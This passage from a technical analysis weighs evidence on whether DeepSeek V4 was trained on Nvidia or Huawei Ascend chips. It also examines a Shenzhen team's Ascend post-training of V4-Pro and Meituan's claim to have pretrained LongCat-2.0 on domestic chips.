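|---|---|---|
| Parameters (active) | 284 billion (13 billion) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) |
| Pretraining tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pretraining operations | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Time on 2,048 H800s at V3's speed | 41 days | 160 days |
| Time on 10,000 Ascend 910Bs at Pangu Ultra MoE's speed | 51 days | 197 days |

The amount of computation alone doesn't rule out either company's chips. Pretraining Flash took about three-quarters as many operations as pretraining V3, and pretraining Pro took about three times as many. Flash accounts for only a fifth of the combined total, so a claim about part of Flash's training covers a small share of the work on V4.

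### Hardware in the technical report

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, gives the token counts, batch sizes and learning rates for both versions. Its description of the pretraining setup omits the chip type, chip count and running time, all of which DeepSeek reported for V3, so readers can't calculate model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The report mentions hardware elsewhere, including in some passages about training.

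DeepSeek's report mentions Ascend when describing a routine for mixture-of-experts layers. The routine divides the experts into small groups, so that the chips can run one group while the tokens for the next are still in transit. DeepSeek says it validated the routine on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's term for its accelerators). The routine was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast for jobs such as generating practice answers in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek doesn't give separate results for the two types of chip, and the version it published with the report was written in CUDA. Engineers can validate a routine like this on a small test system, so the passage isn't evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascend chips.

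The clearest evidence about training comes from the backward pass, which inference doesn't have. DeepSeek wanted each training step to give identical results when repeated, so that engineers could trace faults. To achieve this, its attention routine keeps a separate running total for each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor) and adds the totals in a fixed order. SMs are the basic blocks of an Nvidia GPU, while Ascend chips have cube and vector units instead. DeepSeek also compared new routines bit for bit with hand-written CUDA ones, and it built V4's training system on V3's, which it had tuned closely to Nvidia hardware.

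DeepSeek mentions "our GPU cluster" in a section on generating practice answers for post-training. This cluster probably uses Nvidia chips, because DeepSeek reserves "NPU" for Ascend when it compares the two platforms, although engineers often use "GPU" loosely for any accelerator.

V4's number formats are another clue to which chips it was trained on. DeepSeek reused its "existing FP8 training framework" in post-training, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native FP8. The 950PR does, but Huawei had planned it for the first quarter of 2026, and DeepSeek had a version of V4 to show to chipmakers by late February, which left too little time for a full pretraining run on that chip. Some of V4's attention calculations also use 4-bit numbers (FP4), which Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's 950s can multiply directly but Nvidia's older Hopper chips can't. This hints that DeepSeek had at least tested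 one of the newer chips, but only weakly, because software can imitate a format the hardware lacks.

Two other details are weak evidence of which chips DeepSeek used. For V4, DeepSeek dropped V3's rule that limited each token to experts on four servers. It may have had a cluster with faster links, but both Nvidia and Huawei sell those. Better scheduling could also explain the change. DeepSeek also reports "notable instability challenges", including repeated loss spikes, but nothing in its account suggests that faulty chips of any make caused them. It traced the problems to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It fixed them by capping those values and by sometimes choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the router.

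### Huawei's claim about Flash

Hours after the release, Huawei said that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to the Reuters journalist Baptista. He quotes Huawei directly on its support for V4 but paraphrases its claim about training, and does not specify the stage of training, the chip generation or the number of chips. He adds that DeepSeek, which trained earlier models on Nvidia chips, did not say whether it had done so for V4.

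"Part of" V4's post-training could mean many things, because the post-training consisted of many separate jobs. DeepSeek trained specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Any of these jobs could have run on a separate Ascend cluster without affecting the pretraining schedule.

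Huawei sells the chips, and its statement gives no figures to check. The statement is still more believable than most of its kind because it claims so little. Huawei would have gained much more from saying that V4-Pro, or all of Flash, was trained on its chips. The statement also fits the earlier report by Liu and Osawa that DeepSeek had chosen Huawei's chips for smaller models and Nvidia's for its largest.

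One later account, 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), contradicts Huawei by describing Ascend's role in the previous generation as inference only. But the site labels this short item as AI-generated, and fuller Chinese reporting from the same day says Ascend was "mainly" used for inference, which is consistent with a small training job.

### The American allegation

According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said on 23 February that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got them. The location matters because renting Blackwells abroad was generally still legal at the time.

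Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to American export controls in general, but its quoted reply doesn't address the chips. In December 2025, after The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia said that smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it follows up every tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. At V4's release, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that DeepSeek had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had not said whether export bans covered them. That acknowledgment may refer only to earlier models.

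Reuters called the official's remarks confirmation by the US government, but they are one anonymous person's account, with no documents, chip count or dates. The Information's report makes the claim more credible, unless the report and the official relied on the same intelligence. The allegation was also immediately useful to opponents of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Washington was deciding how freely to allow those sales, and two former Biden administration officials told Reuters that the DeepSeek case showed why it should not allow them.

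According to Reuters, the official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips and publicly claim to have used Huawei's chips for training. DeepSeek did leave the training chips out of its report, but that is consistent with ordinary secrecy as well as a cover-up. If DeepSeek was trying to hide its use of Nvidia hardware, it did so poorly, because the report is full of Nvidia terms. The claim about training on Huawei's chips came from Huawei, not DeepSeek, and covered only part of Flash's training.

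Nvidia chips probably pretrained both versions of V4. The training code is better evidence for this than the official's statement, because outsiders can read DeepSeek's description of the code. It is less clear whether the chips were Blackwells, as the official said, or Hopper chips that DeepSeek already owned. The most likely use of Ascend chips was a post-training job for Flash.

### How "supports Ascend" became "trained on Ascend"

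In February, two people told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' early access to V4, but none to Nvidia or AMD. This broke with normal practice and was easy to take as a sign that DeepSeek had moved its training to Chinese chips.

Early access lets a chipmaker tune its software so that customers can run the model quickly from the day of release. The developer needs a nearly finished model to share, so by then most of the training is already done, on whatever chips it chose. Developers routinely give AMD early copies of models that were not trained on AMD chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*. He was worried about which platform developers would build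 on, which doesn't depend on which chips DeepSeek trained the model on.

Release-day support for a chip is no better as evidence that V4 was trained on it. Huawei announced in a livestream that its 950PR and 950DT had "day zero" support for V4, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. TrendForce lists the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon as ready on the same day, and NVIDIA, which had no early access, also pointed developers to day-zero instructions for running V4 on Blackwell. If support showed which chips were used for training, V4 would have been trained on all three companies' chips. TrendForce also reports that Huawei supplied sample code for fine-tuning V4 on its supernodes, but that code is for customers who want to adapt the finished model.

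DeepSeek's own comments about the 950 also concerned inference. It charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash because it was short of high-end computing power. It expected to cut Pro's price sharply once Huawei shipped 950 supernodes in quantity later in the year.

Coverage of the release blurred these distinctions. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Huawei's chips had done some of "the V4's training", omitting that the claim covered only Flash. BTW Media attributed the confirmation to DeepSeek instead of Huawei. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), on a Hangzhou government site, correctly reported that DeepSeek had tested one routine on both platforms, but presented this as a break with Chinese developers' reliance on CUDA for both training and inference. Quartz (2026) was more careful, reporting that outsiders did not know how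 much of the training had run on each company's chips.

Mugglehead's *DeepSeek reportedly completes major AI training run without Nvidia chips* (2026) describes a project in Shenzhen in which researchers outside DeepSeek post-trained the published V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. The article's first sentence correctly credits "Chinese researchers", but anyone who read only the headline would conclude that DeepSeek had trained its own model without Nvidia chips.

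### The plan to train V5 on Ascend

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to pretrain its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) attributes the newspaper's report to several people in the industry's supply chain. Such people usually know more about chip orders than about how DeepSeek will use the chips. The longer version of the story, 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), includes no confirmation from DeepSeek or Huawei.

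Other outlets repeated the claim within a day. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarized the newspaper's story. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, added the chip generation and the year. Neither detail appears in the version 东方财富网 published, so they may come from another source, but these reports are not separate confirmations of the claim.

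The plan also conflicts with a Bloomberg report from September, summarized by TechNode (2026). People familiar with the matter said DeepSeek intended to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and had no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek may have changed its mind in the following two months, it may plan to train V5 on a different cluster, or one group of sources may be wrong.

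Training on Ascend would be easier now than in 2025, when DeepSeek reportedly tried it with R2. The Ascend 950 generation supports FP8, so DeepSeek could keep the number format it has used since V3. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek also published Ascend versions of its main software components, including its libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. 东方财富网 reports that these match its Nvidia components one for one, and that Huawei opened low-level chip instructions to make the work possible. In 2025, DeepSeek would have had to write much of this software while also trying to train a model.

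In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. They argue that DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere and that Huawei needs a leading lab to prove its chips. But they also found that DeepSeek may have difficulty getting the thousands of well-matched chips it would need for a large training run. Huawei sells many versions of the 950 because only some of its processors and memory stacks meet the full specification.

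DeepSeek could repeat V4-Pro's entire pretraining with far fewer than 160,000 chips. With 20,000 950DTs at a peak of 486 TFLOPS each and an MFU of 30%, it would take about 38 days. Whether DeepSeek gets the chips in time depends on Huawei's production, which Bloomberg's sources said was also limiting the Inner Mongolia project.

An announcement that V5 was "trained on Ascend" would leave the same doubts as Huawei's sentence about Flash. To confirm the plan, DeepSeek would have to state that pretraining ran on Ascend from random parameters, or say which checkpoint it started from and what hardware that checkpoint was trained on. It would also need to name the chip generation and publish the same figures for the run as it did for V3. A log of crashes and restarts would be especially useful, since industry sources cited instability as a weakness of Chinese chips in 2025. Outsiders can already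 test the published Ascend software on their own clusters to check whether DeepSeek's speed figures are plausible.

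## Post-training DeepSeek V4 on Ascend 910C chips

Because DeepSeek published V4's weights, a group in Shenzhen could post-train V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter version, on Huawei's 910Cs. The group announced the result in June 2026. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun et al., 2026), published in July, gives unusually detailed measurements of how an Ascend cluster spends its time when training a model of this size.

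### The participants and the number of chips

The technical report names the AI Training Platform Team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and lists more than 60 contributors without naming their employers. The Shenzhen government's announcement of 5 June named more organizations. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the institute worked with Huawei, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. 凤凰网科技 adds that the Huawei staff came from its technical services division.

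The headline of James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes Huawei as the team's leader, but the government's text, reprinted in 新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026), lists the institute first and Huawei among its partners. Either way, the team had more access to Huawei engineers than most Ascend customers do.

Feng reports that the cluster had at least 1,000 Huawei chips. The technical report gives a chip count only for a smaller run on V4-Flash, which used 128 "NPUs" in eight servers. Each NPU has 64 GB of memory, half as much as a 910C card, so the team was counting dies, and the run used 64 cards. It's less clear whether the government was counting dies or cards.

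A rough calculation favors dies. 凤凰网科技 reported that each training step took 27 seconds and that MFU reached 34.9%. The team's profiling used batches of 1,024 texts. If the texts were 8,192 tokens long, as in the team's fine-tuning recipe, then:

*6 × 49 billion × 1,024 × 8,192 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per step*

*2.5 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 27 seconds ÷ 1,000 chips ≈ 91 TFLOPS per chip*

That is 24% of a die's peak of about 376 TFLOPS, but only 12% of a card's. The formula leaves out attention, so the actual percentages would be somewhat higher. The reported MFU therefore fits 1,000 dies, or about 500 cards, better than 1,000 cards, though longer texts would change the answer.

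### Why training started at 11.67% MFU

The team began with an open-source training recipe that reached an MFU of 11.67%, or about 44 TFLOPS per die. The recipe may have been Huawei's. When V4 came out, Huawei said it had adapted its A3 supernodes, which contain 910Cs, for training the model, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*.

By the usual rule of 16 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro's training state takes up about 25,600 GB, enough to fill 400 dies before they hold any intermediate results. The team therefore had to divide the model as well as the data, and it combined four methods:

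- **Data parallelism** gives different texts to separate copies of the model. The copies combine their gradients before the next step, so that they all make the same adjustment.
- **Tensor parallelism**, which DeepSeek avoided when training V3, splits individual matrices across several chips.
- **Pipeline parallelism** is the assembly-line arrangement that Huawei used for Pangu Ultra, with successive groups of layers on different chips.
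- **Expert parallelism** puts a layer's experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them.

In the team's profile of a training step, communication took 40.76 seconds, or 52.2% of the time the chips spent running operations, which implies a total of about 78 seconds. This is close to the June figures, since a step that takes 27 seconds at an MFU of 34.9% would take about 81 seconds at 11.67%.

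Tensor and data parallelism together accounted for 48.4% of the communication time, and pipeline parallelism for 36.7%. Much of the pipeline time was spent waiting for another stage to finish. Expert parallelism accounted for only 14.5%, which is surprising given how much work DeepSeek and Huawei had put into expert traffic for earlier models. The team attributes this low share to the supernode's fast links.

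### Sparse attention and idle matrix units

The chips spent the rest of the time calculating, and were much better at some calculations than others. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the Ascend's cube units busy about 85% of the time, and multiplication in the model's experts kept them busy about 95% of the time. These multiplications use blocks of numbers in a predictable order, so the chip can load one block while multiplying another.

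V4's sparse attention is less predictable. To reduce computation on long texts, the model compares each token with a limited selection of earlier passages instead of everything before it. The selection depends on the text, so the chip has to locate each passage, gather them from different parts of memory and then do a fairly small amount of arithmetic. In the backward pass, it also has to write gradients to those scattered locations.

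The backward pass of sparse attention took more computing time than any other operation, 16.86%, but the arithmetic units worked for only about a tenth of that time. Another routine, which trains the part of the model that selects passages, kept the chip's scalar unit busy 96% of the time. This unit handles addresses and other bookkeeping, and the matrix units mostly waited for it. In total, sparse attention took about a quarter of computing time, slightly more than ordinary and expert matrix multiplication combined.

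Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, argue that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend. The model could still be hard to train on Ascend, because training, unlike inference, includes a backward pass.

V4-Pro also needed many small operations, such as additions and conversions between number formats. The profiled step contained 206,503 computing operations, and the 58% that finished in under 20 microseconds took up only 2.2% of computing time. Somewhat longer operations were a bigger problem, because each read its data from main memory, did something simple and wrote the result back for the next one to read. The vector units, which handle this work, spent only about 15% of their time calculating.

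### Rearranging the model across the chips

The original layout split matrices across four chips because a 64 GB die had too little memory for larger pieces. The team instead split the attention matrices across two chips and stopped splitting the experts' matrices. The chips then had fewer partial results to combine and multiplied larger matrices, which suits the cube units.

The team kept eight pipeline stages but gave each chip several short stretches of layers, as Huawei had done with Pangu Ultra, so that later stages could start sooner. Like Huawei, it decided against DeepSeek's DualPipe because it needed extra memory, and the chips were already using up to 54.6 of their 64 GB. The benefit would also have been limited, because DualPipe mainly hides expert traffic, which took much less time than the other kinds of communication. The team's recipe for continued pretraining of the smaller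 V4-Flash has no pipeline stages, and China Telecom later removed them from a much larger Ascend run.

The chips can't send tokens to their experts until they have determined how many each expert will receive. The team also moved the calculation for V4's shared expert into this wait, when the cube units would otherwise be idle. The shared expert processes every token, regardless of routing.

### Using the servers' ordinary memory

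The optimizer's running averages and its high-precision copy of the parameters take up 12 bytes per parameter, or about 19,200 GB for V4-Pro. The team moved them to the servers' CPU memory.

The team divided the data into chunks so that the accelerator would spend less time waiting for transfers. While the accelerator updates one chunk, the server sends the next and takes back the previous one, so most of the transfer happens during computation. The method also frees memory, which lets the accelerators process larger batches and repeat fewer calculations.

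### An AI agent that tunes chip code

The third group of changes was to kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. Few programmers know how to write fast kernels for Ascend, and language models have been trained on much less Ascend code than CUDA code. The team built an AI agent called AuraKernel to improve the most important kernels.

AuraKernel starts with a mathematical model of the chip. A kernel has to split its data into blocks that fit the chip's small, fast memories. For each possible block size, the model estimates how long the chip would spend loading data, calculating and writing results. These stages overlap, so the slowest one determines the total time, and a solver looks for the block size that makes that stage as short as possible. On ordinary matrix multiplication, this step alone cut the running time by 6.55%.

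A language model then proposes changes to the code. The system compiles each version, checks its output and times it on a real Ascend chip. It keeps a version only if it is at least 2% faster than the best so far, because smaller differences could be measurement noise. If one approach stops helping, the agent returns to an earlier version and tries a different approach. The agent can't edit the correctness test or move calculations outside the part being timed, because either would make it easy to fake an improvement.

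In sparse attention, neighboring tokens select almost the same earlier passages, with an overlap of about 99.8%, but the original kernel fetched those passages again for every token. The new kernel processes several neighboring tokens together and fetches the shared passages once, which made the backward pass 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. AuraKernel also sped up 14 simpler kernels by an average of 2.06 times. The largest speedup was 11.9 times, for a routine that had processed parts of the attention mechanism one after another.

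The team also merged chains of small operations so that intermediate results stayed on the chip. A simple formula that the model applies between matrix multiplications had required 5,376 operations per step. Merging reduced this to 896 and cut the time from 1.48 seconds to 0.17. Elsewhere, the Python code converted 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones too early, which doubled the data that later operations had to move. Converting them inside the chip saved about 0.4 seconds per step.

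Together, these changes raised MFU to 34.22%, 2.93 times the starting level. The 34.9% reported in June may come from a different run or a different way of measuring. The merged operations saved about 6.7 seconds of chip time per step, and the faster attention backward pass saved about 1.2 seconds. If the full step fell from about 80 seconds to 27, most of the gain probably came from the new layout and better use of memory rather than from the AI agent.

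The final MFU is a little higher than the 30% Huawei claimed for Pangu Ultra MoE. If the team calculated MFU using a peak of 752 TFLOPS per card, each 910C card did about 257 TFLOPS of useful work, two-thirds of what DeepSeek measured for an H800 when training V3. DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of that run, and V3 has simpler attention than V4, so this is only a rough comparison of the chips.

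### How long the cluster ran without failing

凤凰网科技 reported that training on V4-Pro ran for more than 1,500 steps without a skipped step or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). 证券时报's *国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练* adds that the run had no interruptions, and both credit the team's monitoring system. 凤凰网科技 also says the training lasted several days. At 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps would take only about 11 hours, so much of the training may have happened before the team reached its final speed.

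*SLAI T-Rex* reports a smaller stability test, in which the team fine-tuned V4-Flash for 800 steps on the 64 cards. The loss fell smoothly, again without skipped steps or NaNs. This is good evidence that the software could complete a fine-tuning job.

The Shenzhen run is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because hardware faults increase with both the number of chips and the running time. A thousand chips running for 11 hours use about 11,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours to pretrain V3, about 240 times as many. A cluster that has a serious fault every two days could easily finish the Shenzhen run without one, but would have dozens during a pretraining run of several months.

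### Teaching V4 to plan schedules and deliveries

The team trained the model in operations research, the mathematics of decisions such as how to schedule nurses, route trucks or choose warehouse sites. Given a problem in ordinary language, the model has to identify the quantities to decide, the goal and the limits, then write a program that the commercial solver Gurobi can run.

Training had two stages. The first was continued pretraining, in which the team trained the finished model further with the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, mainly on documents about operations research. The team then fine-tuned the model on 8,881 problems with worked solutions, which remained from an initial 10,000 after cleaning. Both stages updated all the parameters, which the announcements call "full-parameter" training. Many cheaper projects train only a small add-on and leave the original model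 unchanged.

The team generated many of the documents automatically. A program created a planning problem with known numbers, and the solver found the best answer. The team then used one language model call to turn the problem into a business story and another to rebuild the mathematics from the story alone. They kept the document only if the rebuilt problem had the same answer and passed other structural checks.

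The table gives V4-Pro's scores in percent, with four attempts allowed per problem.

| Benchmark | Original V4-Pro | After fine-tuning only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT (turning text into a mathematical problem) | 86.51 | 89.97 | 92.04 |
| OptiBench (a broader range of problems) | 70.00 | 69.50 | 70.17 |
| B4O-Feasible (writing a program that works) | 80.23 | 86.04 | 85.17 |
| B4O-ORGEval (matching the structure of a reference solution) | 43.91 | 61.43 | 61.93 |
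| Average | 70.16 | 76.74 | 77.33 |

The improvement matters for judging the hardware because a fast training run can still damage the model, for example through wrong gradients. V4-Pro got better at the subject it was trained on, and its scores on general tests mostly held steady or rose, so the rewritten kernels must have been accurate enough for this run.

The scores are weaker evidence of how much new ability the training created. Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning, and the largest part was on ORGEval, which requires answers in a particular form. When the team put five worked examples in the original V4-Flash's prompt, its ORGEval score rose from 34.26% to 71.57% without any further training. Much of what the model learned from fine-tuning may therefore have been which form to use. Training the larger V4-Pro also brought no obvious advantage. With four attempts per problem,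 the trained V4-Flash averaged 78.9%, slightly above V4-Pro.

### The distance from pretraining

The team started with DeepSeek's finished weights, so the result provides no evidence about the chips that originally pretrained V4, which were probably Nvidia's. It also doesn't test the unstable early part of pretraining. A reader could think the team pretrained the model itself, because the government's text contrasts inference with training all of a model's parameters "from scratch".

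With the batch size and text length assumed above, 1,500 steps cover about 13 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. The team left reinforcement learning, a large part of DeepSeek's own post-training of V4, for future work.

At an MFU of 34.22%, 10,000 910C cards could do all the arithmetic of V4-Pro's pretraining in about 44 days, so speed is no longer the obvious obstacle. It is unclear whether a cluster that large could sustain this efficiency for weeks. It would be 20 times the size of the Shenzhen cluster, if that one had about 500 cards. With more chips, there are more faults and more communication between supernodes, where the links are slower.

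Outside commentators have treated the project as progress, but not as conclusive. Feng called it a major step forward but wrote that Chinese chipmakers had struggled with training, though they had succeeded in inference. In October, three months after the technical report came out, Shan and Patel described Huawei's software as already "mature and well developed", but they still thought Huawei needed a leading lab to prove its chips. However efficiently the project ran, it doesn't meet that standard, because it was a research institute fine-tuning a model that DeepSeek had already built.

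## Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and its 50,000 unnamed domestic chips

On 30 June 2026, less than a month after the Shenzhen announcement, Meituan said it had pretrained LongCat-2.0, a model the size of V4-Pro, from scratch on Chinese chips and was serving it on them too. LongCat-2.0 is the largest model for which any developer has made both claims. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for an average token.

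Thirteen days earlier, Shen had written that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on domestic chips. A preview of LongCat-2.0 was already public, and the article's keywords include it, so Shen probably knew about it. Either Meituan hadn't yet made its claim about pretraining, or Shen didn't count LongCat among China's top models.

### What Meituan says about the cluster

Meituan is more direct about where its chips come from in Chinese than in English. Reuters quotes its WeChat statement as saying that it can now train large models "on domestic computing clusters", and puts the number of chips at 50,000. In the English model card, *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan writes that training and deployment "are built entirely on AI ASIC superpods", which it calls "alternative hardware platforms". (An ASIC is a chip designed for a narrow range of tasks, and a superpod is a supernode.) Nugraha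 (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, compared the English launch post with the press coverage and found that the words "domestic", "China" and "Chinese" never appear in the post. Meituan doesn't name a chip maker in either language.

The launch post gives the cluster's size as "over 50K AI ASICs". It also describes "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", each with up to 48 machines, but Meituan must have meant tens of thousands of chips. With eight cards in each machine, 20,000 full superpods would hold 7.7 million cards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, made 800,000 Ascend units in all of 2025.

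The model card had a similar slip. An early version put pretraining at "millions of accelerator-hours", but 50,000 chips would use up even nine million hours in only seven and a half days. The version Nugraha quotes has "accelerator-days", which fits the running time of more than a month given in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering post.

Meituan hasn't published a technical report on LongCat-2.0. According to Nugraha, a user asked for one on 5 July and had received no reply by early August. Without a published fault log or measured speed per chip, LongCat-2.0 is much less well documented than the 8,192-card run that China Telecom described later in the year.

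### Keeping 50,000 chips in agreement

Meituan reports in the model card that pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens "with no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". This doesn't rule out ordinary crashes and restarts. There were probably many, since 50,000 chips running for 35 days use 42 million chip-hours, 16 times as many as DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3.

杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that Meituan cut the daily fault rate, averaged over a month, by more than 70%. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many faults remained. The system can keep running on fewer cards when some fail. It also finds faulty network links, routes traffic around them and returns repaired links to use after a stress test.

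Meituan took particular care over faults that change the results without stopping the run. Like DeepSeek with V4, it wrote routines that give identical results when repeated, so any difference between repeats points to a fault rather than harmless rounding. The team combined these bitwise comparisons with checks for bit flips, hardware errors that turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

The routines also add numbers in a fixed order, which affects how totals are rounded. They add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. This tends to be more accurate than adding thousands of small numbers to one growing total.

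Meituan claims in its launch post that training throughput is over 35% higher than with "a naive implementation", while 杨 reports that MFU rose 1.5 times. Throughput and MFU rise together when the model and chips stay the same, so the two figures probably have different baselines. Tabbit attributes a gain of about 30% to the supernodes.

Some of the engineering dealt with a shortage of memory. LongCat-2.0 has a lookup table of 135 billion parameters for short sequences of tokens. The table requires very little arithmetic, but in 16-bit numbers it takes up 270 GB, more than four 64 GB chips can hold. Meituan therefore divided the table among chips separately, in addition to using its five existing kinds of parallelism.

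### Why people think the chip is the Ascend 910C

The best clue to who made the chips is a WeChat post in which Meituan credits the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL) with making training more stable, as Shen (2026) reports in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. HCCL passes data between Huawei's Ascend chips, as NCCL does between Nvidia's. Meituan would have had no reason to work on HCCL's error handling if its cluster used another company's chips.

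Other clues help identify which Ascend chip Meituan used. Nugraha quotes Meituan as saying that its accelerators have "significantly less per-device memory than an H800 (80 GB)". That fits the 910C if Meituan counted each 64 GB die as a device, as Huawei's software does, rather than each card. The supernode size also fits, because the 384 cards in Huawei's CloudMatrix384, at eight per server, make 48 machines.

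Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoDs appear among the keywords of Shen's article on the launch, so some people evidently suspected that generation instead. It fits the evidence badly:

| Clue | 910B | 910C | 950PR or 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses HCCL | yes | yes | yes |
| Less than 80 GB per device | yes (64 GB) | yes (64 GB per die) | no (96–144 GB) |
| Supernodes of up to 48 machines | no obvious match | exact match | no obvious match |
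| Available in time | yes | yes | PR barely, DT no |

The last row depends on when Meituan trained the model. An anonymous model called Owl Alpha appeared on the model marketplace OpenRouter in late April. Users soon identified it as LongCat-2.0 by comparing the two, and an example in Meituan's documentation still shows the model calling itself "OWL". Pretraining had taken more than a month, followed by further training on long texts and post-training, so Meituan must have started by about early March. Epoch AI reports that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter, which would have left Meituan very little time to install 50,000 of them. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the end of the year.

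xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, lists another clue, network connections of 200 gigabits per second. This is weak evidence, because servers with many kinds of chip use such connections. Tabbit also mentions the 200-gigabit cards in connection with inference rather than training.

Huawei is almost certainly the supplier, and the 910C is by far the most likely chip, though the 910B remains possible. According to Nugraha's summary, Meituan's instructions for running the model on Ascend name Huawei's Atlas A2 servers, which belong to the 910B generation. But they also list 16 chips per server, the same number *SLAI T-Rex* gives when it counts 910C dies. Neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed the chip, and both xyzlabs and Tabbit describe the 910C as an inference.

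### Could 50,000 chips have done it?

The usual formula gives the amount of arithmetic:

*6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations*

This is about the same as for V4-Pro. The time it would take depends on what Meituan means by a chip and on the chip's peak speed, which has to be assumed because Meituan hasn't named the chip. The table uses the usual figures for the 910C and a lower one, equivalent to 600 TFLOPS per card, from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

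| If each of the 50,000 chips is | Assumed peak (TFLOPS, 16-bit) | Days at 20% MFU | Days at 35% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 910C die | 376 | 31 | 18 |
| a 910C card, lower figure | 600 | 19 | 11 |
| a 910C card, usual figure | 752 | 16 | 9 |

All of these times are short enough to be practical. Meituan also published a speed, which allows a closer check. According to 杨, the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. At one trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, which agrees with "more than a month". The speed of each chip follows:

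*6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second*

*3.3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 50,000 ≈ 67 TFLOPS per chip*

That is 18% of a die's peak but only 9% of a card's. By the same formula, Huawei got 57 TFLOPS from each chip when training Pangu Ultra MoE, and the Shenzhen team got about 91 from each 910C die on a far smaller cluster. Meituan's figure is believable if the company was counting dies, which the remark about memory also suggests. The "50,000-card" cluster in the Chinese announcement may therefore have had about 25,000 physical cards, in roughly 65 full supernodes. That would be about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2025 production, so supply was no obstacle.

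xyzlabs cites a Chinese article that puts Meituan's MFU above 30%, which doesn't fit the other reported numbers. At that utilization, 50,000 dies would process 1.7 trillion tokens a day and finish the run in three weeks. Meituan may have measured MFU during its best period, counted operations that the formula leaves out, or used fewer chips for much of the run. Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra MoE have a similar gap.

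The calculation can't confirm which chips trained the model, because about 9,700 H800s, at the speed DeepSeek got from them with V3, would also process a trillion tokens a day. Meituan's figures do little to verify one another, since the running time is the number of tokens divided by the daily speed.

### Doubts about scale and about the starting point

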